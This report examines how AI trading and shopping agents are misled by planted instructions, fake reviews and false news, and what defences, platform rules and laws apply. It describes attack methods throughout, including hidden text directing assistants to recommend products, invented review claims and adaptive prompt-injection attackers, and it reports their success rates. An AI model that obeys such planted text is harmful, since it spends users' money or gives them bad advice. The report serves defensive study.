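A trading program that discards every flagged item loses about ten genuine stories for each fake it avoids. Discarding them is worthwhile if acting on a fake costs more than about ten times as much as missing a genuine story, which is plausible for bankruptcy reports but probably not for routine announcements. A person could check the flagged items instead, but at 30 seconds each that would take 91 hours.

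Planted instructions are even rarer than the fakes in this example. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, the same filter would flag about 1,300 pages for each one that contained an instruction. An agent may encounter planted instructions more often if attackers target the pages it is likely to visit.

Better filters can't catch a false report that reads like a true one, because the wording can be identical. The Chicago Tribune's article about United Airlines was accurate in 2002 but badly misleading in 2008, though its text hadn't changed. Filters work better on fakes with a distinctive style, such as paid stock promotions.

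### Checking the source

A digital signature lets a program check who published a text. The publisher signs the text with a private key, and the program uses the matching public key to confirm that the key's holder signed it and that it hasn't changed since. The check takes less than a millisecond, so even fast traders can use it. A trading program that accepted only signed AP news would have ignored the tweet that hackers posted from the AP's Twitter account in 2013, unless the account had signed its posts automatically. A signed date could also have stopped Google News from treating the old United story as new.

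Provenance standards document a file's history. The best known, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed record of who made a file and how they edited it. Websites often remove these records when they process images, so a missing record is weak evidence of a fake.

Signatures and provenance records don't show that a claim is true, since a company can sign a false press release. They can also hurt small publishers, because a program that trusts only known signers will ignore an honest local reporter who isn't one of them, even if that reporter has the story first.

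A program can also wait for a second outlet to confirm a story. Suppose each outlet repeats 5% of the false reports it receives. If two outlets check independently, both repeat a false report only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If the second outlet copies the first, the rate stays at 5%, but the program still counts two sources.

Sources can appear to agree because one repeated another, as happened with the false tariff headline in April 2025, when Reuters published a story crediting CNBC. Attackers can also fake agreement, as Chen and colleagues did with their planted pages. Software can catch some copying by comparing wording or tracing who credits whom, but copying is harder to recognise in stories that combine several earlier ones.

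Traders lose profit on real news when they wait for confirmation. In the RavenPack data, more than a third of the two-minute price move after highly relevant stories came in the first 10 seconds. CNBC reported the White House's denial of the tariff headline 22 minutes after the first known post on X. A program that waits that long will miss most of the profit from real news, and one that always requires a second outlet will miss true exclusives.

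### Counting repeated claims once

Shopping agents can usually take longer over checks. In a November 2026 study, Hou and colleagues built a defence called Antidote, designed to make recommendations depend less on a narrow set of products and on repetition in reviews. They tested it on 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews from JD and Taobao.

The first part of Antidote picks a product feature that is uncommon in the initial search results, adds it to the query and searches again. On JD, the products found this way covered 24% of a category's listed features, compared with 16% for the same number of searches with random extra terms.

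The second part uses an LLM to extract specific claims from the reviews, such as a battery lasting all day. It discards general praise and merges claims that mean the same thing. The ranking model then receives each claim once, without a count of how many people made it. Positive and negative claims stay separate, so praise for a battery doesn't cancel out complaints about it.

The attack added invented product claims to reviews of the product that the model had ranked last. The table shows how many places the product rose when GPT-5.5 did the ranking.

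| Share of reviews with invented claims | No defence | Best rival defence | Antidote's review merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 28 | 21 | 13 |
| 100% | 40 | 30 | 14 |

Merging helps much more against many invented claims than against a few. It doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a claim from one fake review can count as much as the same claim from hundreds of real customers. It works better against general praise. When the researchers added praise to every review of the product, the product rose only two places under the full system.

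Antidote also slightly improved ordinary recommendations. On Taobao, the share of the top ten products that another LLM judged relevant rose from 56.0% to 58.2%. But a recommendation took 34 seconds instead of 20 and used more than twice as many tokens. Most of the delay came from the extra searches. Merging reviews alone added about three seconds, and a shop could do some of that work in advance. The extra searches can help less visible brands but can also bring in more unreliable pages.

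### Training models to ignore instructions

AI developers train their models to treat instructions in outside text as information rather than orders. Google does this by collecting attacks from its own testers, automated systems, outside researchers and public reports, then generating variations and using them to retrain both its filters and Gemini (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Gavish reports that the attack success rate fell but gives no figures.

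Anthropic publishes much more detail. Its September 2026 system card, a report on a model's safety tests, gives these results for Claude Fable 5.1. The safeguards in the last column include software that scans incoming text for planted instructions and, in the browser test, a program that can block risky actions.

| Test | Attack conditions | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
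|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | Fixed attacks selected from public competitions | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Strong attacker trained on the same scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.9% of attempts | 12.8% |
| Operating a computer, 14 scenarios | Attacker optimized on the same scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
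| Browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed on an older Claude model, 10 attempts each | 2.6% of attempts | 0% |

The high attack success rate in the coding test came entirely from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered whenever a filter for cybersecurity risks blocked a request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging for future models, but users of the whole system are still exposed to attacks on the older model.

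Anthropic says the coding and computer tests are harsher than most real attacks, because a real attacker doesn't usually know the exact setup and risks detection by trying repeatedly. But attackers can practise privately on a public product. With 200 attempts per scenario, the strong coding attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios without safeguards and in 36 with them. A low success rate per attempt can therefore be misleading if the attacker needs only one success.

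Models have quickly become better at resisting fixed attacks. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reported an attack success rate of 3.70% in browser tests without safeguards, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 browsing tasks, first with fixed adversarial instructions and then with an attacker that could revise them, for up to 64 attempts in total. The fixed instructions succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. With revisions, the success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five.

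The attacks were better at changing answers than at triggering actions. For Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks where the goal was to change the answer, and on 8% of those where the agent had to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. Defences that guard only an agent's actions therefore still leave users exposed to bad advice.

### Why the measured rates disagree

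Results from different tests are hard to compare because the tests count successful attacks differently. In *INFUSE* (2026), an LLM judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful on average across the models tested, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. The gap was much larger in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), which scored the same recorded runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when any use of the tool the attacker wanted counted, but 1.2% when the agent had to use it in the way the attacker wanted. The first method would count an agent that emailed the user's colleague, for example, even if it sent the attacker nothing.

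The same study found a fault that kept 91% of the planted instructions from reaching the agent, although the benchmark still counted those attempts as attacks. After the researchers corrected all the faults they had found, one model's attack success rate fell from 62.8% to zero. The model had received the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and did not follow it in any of them.

Some test results also can't be reliably compared between companies. On the test of mixed tasks, Anthropic reports that the most resistant rival model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 9.2% attack success rate within 15 attempts, and that most others had rates of 24% to 53%. But Anthropic's coding and computer tests use Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against comparing different companies' models on Shade because its developers trained it against Claude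 models.

Even results for the same model can change. The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's general test. Anthropic reported 4.8% in its September card, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added. Some companies publish very little to compare. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's latest card covered four kinds of agent task, OpenAI's covered one, and Google's had no injection results.

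All these rates concern planted instructions. They don't show how often a model believes an invented review or a false news report.

### Keeping outside text away from actions

A system can also prevent planted text from determining an agent's actions. In one design, one model receives only the user's request and writes a fixed plan. A second model reads the web pages but can't use any tools, and it returns only the information the plan requires. Ordinary software then carries out the plan.

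Suppose a user wants the cheapest camping stove from three named shops. The agent's plan is to fetch the three prices, compare them and show the user the result. If a page contains an instruction to buy something else, it can't add a purchase to that plan. The page can still supply a false price, so the separation controls what the agent does but doesn't make its information reliable.

The main drawback is that the agent is less flexible. If a shop has moved its stoves to another page, the agent may have to stop because its plan didn't allow for that. Some tasks also depend on outside instructions, such as carrying out the requests in an email from a colleague.

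Google uses a looser approach in Workspace. Gavish lists checks on web links, requests for the user's approval, and rules about which tools an agent can use one after another. A rule could, for example, stop an agent from sending an email straight after reading a suspicious document. Google can update these rules without retraining a model, so it can respond quickly to new attacks. But strict rules block some legitimate combinations of actions.

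### Purchase confirmation and position limits

Asking the user to confirm a purchase is most useful when the mistake is obvious, such as paying for a licence the user never asked for. It helps less when the agent has chosen a plausible but inferior stove because of fake reviews. The confirmation screen should get the seller, product and price directly from the payment system, because a misled agent's summary could repeat the false information.

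The base-rate problem also affects people who approve purchases. If only one purchase in 1,000 is bad, they may stop reading the screen. Asking only about large purchases or new sellers reduces the interruptions but makes buying from a small, unfamiliar shop less convenient.

A position limit caps how much of an account a trading program can put into one investment. In the study by Yan and colleagues, one agent put as much as 77% of its money into a single stock. If that stock fell 76%, as United's did in 2008, the account would lose about 59%. With a 10% limit, it would lose 7.6%. The limit would also reduce the gains from a correct trade on real news.

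The broker should enforce an agent's position limit, since the agent can misjudge its own holdings. Position limits do little to protect the wider market if thousands of accounts sell at once.

### Trading halts and price bands

US regulators added protections after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute pause in trading for S&P 500 shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. But some trades went through at extreme prices before the pause began.

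In April 2013, exchanges began to replace those pauses with price bands that block such trades. For most of the day, shares in large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies, the limit is 10%. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands. If the market for a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

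United's shares stood at $11.85 shortly before they fell to $3.00 in 2008. If that had been the average price, a 5% price band would have blocked trades below about $11.26, and a 10% band those below about $10.67. The first five-minute pause would probably have ended before Bloomberg posted United's denial, so the shares could then have fallen further in steps. The actual halt lasted 83 minutes, which gave investors time to see the correction.

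A separate rule halts the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. The first two halts normally last 15 minutes, and the third ends trading for the day. The AP tweet moved the index by less than 1%, which is too little to trigger a halt. The rule also doesn't stop a false rally, such as the one in April 2025, because only falls trigger it.

Halts also delay trading on real news and can prevent people who urgently need to sell from selling. On 24 August 2015, almost 1,300 pauses in 471 US-listed shares and funds made it harder for traders to value some of the funds. The price bands also don't cover cryptocurrencies, so an agent trading Bitcoin can't rely on them.

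## What do platform rules and the law forbid?

Google and Microsoft both forbid attempts to manipulate the AI answers in their search engines, but their harshest penalty is removing a site from their results. Financial law is much tougher. Spreading a lie to move a share price can be fraud in the United States and market abuse in the European Union, and it probably doesn't matter if the lie misled only a program. The law is least settled on who pays when an AI agent follows a planted instruction and spends its user's money.

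### Google's May 2026 change

Google's spam policies now forbid "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google added this wording on 15 May 2026, according to its *Latest documentation updates*, which calls the change a clarification. The previous definition of spam covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the change followed a BBC investigation showing how easily web pages could mislead AI answers.

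The penalties are the same as for other spam. A site may rank lower or disappear from the results, either automatically or through a "manual action" by a human reviewer. A site that keeps evading the rules can also lose its place in features such as Top Stories. Since April, Google has said it may take manual action based on spam reports, which gives competitors a reason to report manipulation.

The new clause is vague because it appears only in the opening definition. Google gives examples of keyword stuffing, cloaking and other practices, but none of manipulating an AI answer. Older rules already cover some cases. White text telling AI systems to recommend a camping stove is hidden text, and an invented award could count as intentionally false information about a business. It's much less clear whether a company breaks the rules by publishing a "best stoves" list with its own stove at the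 top.

The rules are also unclear on paid mentions. PPC Land (2026) lists "inauthentic mentions" among the practices the spam policies cover, but the policy page has no such category. The Google passage PPC Land quotes says that seeking such mentions isn't as helpful as it might seem, which sounds more like advice than a ban. The clause also covers only AI responses in Google Search and doesn't mention the separate Gemini app, which repeated Thomas Germain's hot dog claim too.

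Google has actively enforced its spam rules since May, but the available reports don't tie any penalty to the new clause. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes an August update that seemed to target mass-produced AI text. In October, a consultant told Schwartz that requests for help with manual actions had gone from almost none to several a week (*Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?*, 2026). The cases involved thin content, scaled content and "pure spam", mostly on the sites of long-standing businesses. This is one consultant's experience, and Google hasn't confirmed an increase.

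Self-promotional lists seem to work badly in Google's AI answers. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports Ray's test of 100 searches for business software. When an AI answer cited a list whose publisher had ranked itself first, it left that company out of its recommendations 83% of the time. A spam penalty could explain this, or the model may have given less weight to a biased source. Ray works with companies that Google has penalized, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

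Google's penalties can depend on where the searcher is. Since August 2026, when a site breaks Google's site reputation policy, Google may rank the offending part of the site separately in the European Economic Area instead of taking manual action. Elsewhere, the site can still face a manual action.

### Other AI search providers

Microsoft's rules are older and more specific. Bing banned prompt injection in 2024 and threatened to demote or remove offenders, as Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* reports. In February 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft expanded the ban into a section on AI manipulation and extended its guidelines to Copilot's answers. It also renamed its rule on keyword stuffing to include "artificially engineered language", meaning text designed to trigger citations or AI responses.

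Bing's guidelines also accept generative engine optimization as legitimate. They advise site owners to state facts directly, use consistent names and keep each page to one subject. A company that follows this advice is also writing to get cited, so Bing's reviewers will have to decide when helpful wording becomes artificial.

Bing's 2024 ban protected only the language models that Bing used, so it may not have covered a "Summarize with AI" button that planted a recommendation in another company's assistant. Microsoft has mainly used technical defences in Copilot against those buttons, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026).

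OpenAI tells publishers much less. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company may block some search results but doesn't prohibit manipulating ChatGPT's answers. Neither does *Publishers and Developers*, which mostly explains how to give OpenAI's crawler access. ChatGPT sometimes uses outside search providers, so a site that one of them removes may also become harder for ChatGPT to find.

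Anthropic instead restricts what people may do with Claude. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) combines its rules on political and commercial deceptive campaigns into one section, in force since 12 November. Southern (2026), in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, reports that the policy names seeding misleading content in the sources that search engines and AI answers use. The policy applies to someone who uses Claude to build a network of fake review sites, but not to someone who builds the same network with another model, even if Claude later reads it.

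### Lies that move prices

The main American rule is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942 under the Securities Exchange Act. It bans false statements of material fact and schemes to defraud in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC must also prove scienter, an intent to deceive, but it doesn't have to prove that the defendant made a profit. Courts generally accept extreme recklessness as scienter, but not ordinary carelessness.

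The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires less proof about the person's state of mind. Article 12 bans spreading information that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the price of a financial instrument. The ban applies if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading. National regulators must be able to fine individuals at least €5 million for the most serious cases, and a separate directive requires criminal penalties for serious intentional manipulation.

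Under the EU rule, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a program received the signal. The American rule gives defendants slightly more to argue about because one of its clauses refers to fraud or deceit "upon any person". But a trading program acts for a person or a company, which loses money. The SEC and prosecutors don't have to prove that any particular investor relied on the lie. Private investors who sue must prove reliance, but under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) they can often argue that they relied on a market price that the lie had distorted.

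American courts have upheld convictions in cases where programs acted on deceptive information. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a trader who placed large orders that he intended to cancel. The orders misled other traders, including high-speed firms that used trading programs.

Text that means nothing to a person is a harder case. Someone might add hidden words to a headline to change the tone score a program gives it, as Rizvani and colleagues did in simulations. The visible headline would still be true, and a reasonable investor wouldn't care about the hidden words, so prosecutors would probably have to argue that the whole plan was a scheme to defraud instead of relying on a false statement.

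*SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a case about a hacker who traded on stolen company results, shows why that might be difficult. The appeals court said that lying about one's identity to get into a computer was plainly deceptive. It left open whether merely exploiting a weakness in the code would be deception or theft.

Exploiting a program's predictable behavior can also be legal. In 2012, Norway's Supreme Court acquitted two day traders who had worked out how a broker's program changed its prices in response to small trades and had used that knowledge to profit. Their orders were genuine, so the ruling gives little legal support to anyone who feeds a program false news.

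### Four hoaxes

The table relies on court filings and announcements by the SEC and the Department of Justice. The accounts of the Craig and Avon cases are allegations.

| Hoax | False claim | Price move | Gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Craig, January 2013 | Tweets saying that two companies were under investigation | Audience fell 28%; Sarepta fell 16% | Very little; the SEC called his trading "largely unsuccessful" | SEC lawsuit and criminal indictment in November 2015 |
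| Avon, May 2015 | A filing that offered $18.75 a share for the company | Rose as much as 20% | About $5,000 | SEC lawsuit and asset freeze in June 2015 |
| Fitbit, November 2016 | A filing that offered to buy the company at a premium | Rose roughly 10% | About $3,100 | SEC lawsuit; guilty plea to securities fraud and a prison sentence |
| SEC account, January 2024 | A post saying that the SEC had approved Bitcoin funds | Bitcoin rose more than $1,000, then fell more than $2,000 | One conspirator received about $50,000 for this and similar phone frauds | 14 months in prison for that conspirator |

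Craig, who lived in Scotland, allegedly set up Twitter accounts resembling those of Muddy Waters and Citron Research, two firms known for exposing corporate fraud. Prosecutors said his tweets cost shareholders more than $1.6 million. According to the SEC, he later used aliases to tweet that the agency would struggle to identify who had sent the earlier tweets. It took almost three years to charge him.

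The Avon and Fitbit hoaxes used the SEC's EDGAR system, which published documents without checking whether a takeover offer was real. A program that relied only on official sources would have accepted both. The fake bidder for Avon was called PTG Capital Partners, a name very similar to TPG, a real investment firm. Three weeks after the Avon hoax, the SEC sued Nedko Nedev, a Bulgarian trader, and accused him of faking news about two other companies as well.

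Robert Murray, an engineer in Virginia, bought Fitbit options minutes before his fake offer appeared. He had read about earlier SEC cases to learn how the agency traced false filings, and he disguised his location. The SEC still charged him about six months later.

In the case of the hijacked SEC account, Eric Council Jr. used a fake ID to get a replacement SIM card for the phone number linked to the account. He then passed the security codes to others, who posted a false announcement that the SEC had approved Bitcoin funds, a day before it actually did. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft and access device fraud, not market manipulation, so prosecutors didn't have to show who had believed the post or whether programs had traded on it.

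United Airlines' shares fell much further in 2008 than any of the shares in the table, but apparently nobody intended to deceive investors, so there was no fraud under Rule 10b-5. Under the EU's current standard, the case would be less clear for the employee who passed on the old article, because a regulator could argue that a financial professional should have noticed its outdated share price.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

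Suppose a planted instruction gets a shopping agent to spend $500 on something its user never wanted. The agent is logged in to the user's account and uses the user's card, so the payment looks normal. The person who planted the instruction may have committed fraud, but may be impossible to find. Any of four other parties could bear the loss.

If the site's owner wrote the instruction, the user has a good claim against the owner. If a stranger left it in a comment, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects the site from liability for what other people post.

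**The user.** Under the E-SIGN Act, a U.S. federal law, a contract made by software acting as an "electronic agent" can be valid if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. An honest shop that received the order could argue that the user chose the agent and gave it a card. The user could reply that the agent had permission to buy only a stove. A shop that planted the instruction that misled the agent would have a much weaker case, because a customer can usually cancel a contract obtained by fraud.

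Liability for a payment also depends on permission. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, but the limit doesn't cover use by someone with "apparent authority". Giving an agent the card may create that authority. Debit card protections similarly exclude many payments made by a person to whom the customer gave access. These rules were written for people, and it's unclear how they apply to an agent that a stranger has misled.

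A company that runs an agent for its customers will find it hard to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. Since January 2026, California law has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that the harm was unforeseeable.

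Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, a developer can be liable for a defect even if a third party exploited it. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as those from a bad purchase or trade. In the United States, the proposed AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules.

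Published attack success rates could help either side in such a lawsuit. The developer could argue that it had warned customers some attacks would work, while the customer could argue that the figures prove the developer knew about the danger and sold the agent anyway.

A user's permission may not be enough to allow an agent onto a site. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the customers' permission didn't amount to permission from Amazon. Perplexity appealed. The case is about access rather than planted text, but a bank or shop could use the same reasoning to deny responsibility for an agent it never approved.

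### Hidden promotion to AI assistants

Consumer law covers false claims about products whether or not an AI assistant passes them on. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Its 2024 rule also bans fake reviews, including AI-written ones, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule forbids a company to present a review site it controls as independent. That provision could apply to some self-promotional "best" lists, but not to those that clearly name the seller as their author.

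Fake reviews are banned in the EU too, and a seller can break EU law by hiding the commercial purpose of a message. Search services must say when somebody has paid for a higher ranking. This requirement would matter if an AI company sold places in its recommendations, but a seller who manipulates the ranking from outside hasn't paid the search service.

Hidden instructions are harder to fit into these laws when they contain no false claim. If a seller hides text in a page telling an assistant to recommend a good stove, the shopper never sees the instruction and may be happy with the purchase. The FTC could argue that the shopper took the recommendation for independent advice when the seller had in effect written it. It would still have to show that this was likely to affect the shopper's choice, which is difficult if the assistant might have recommended the stove anyway.
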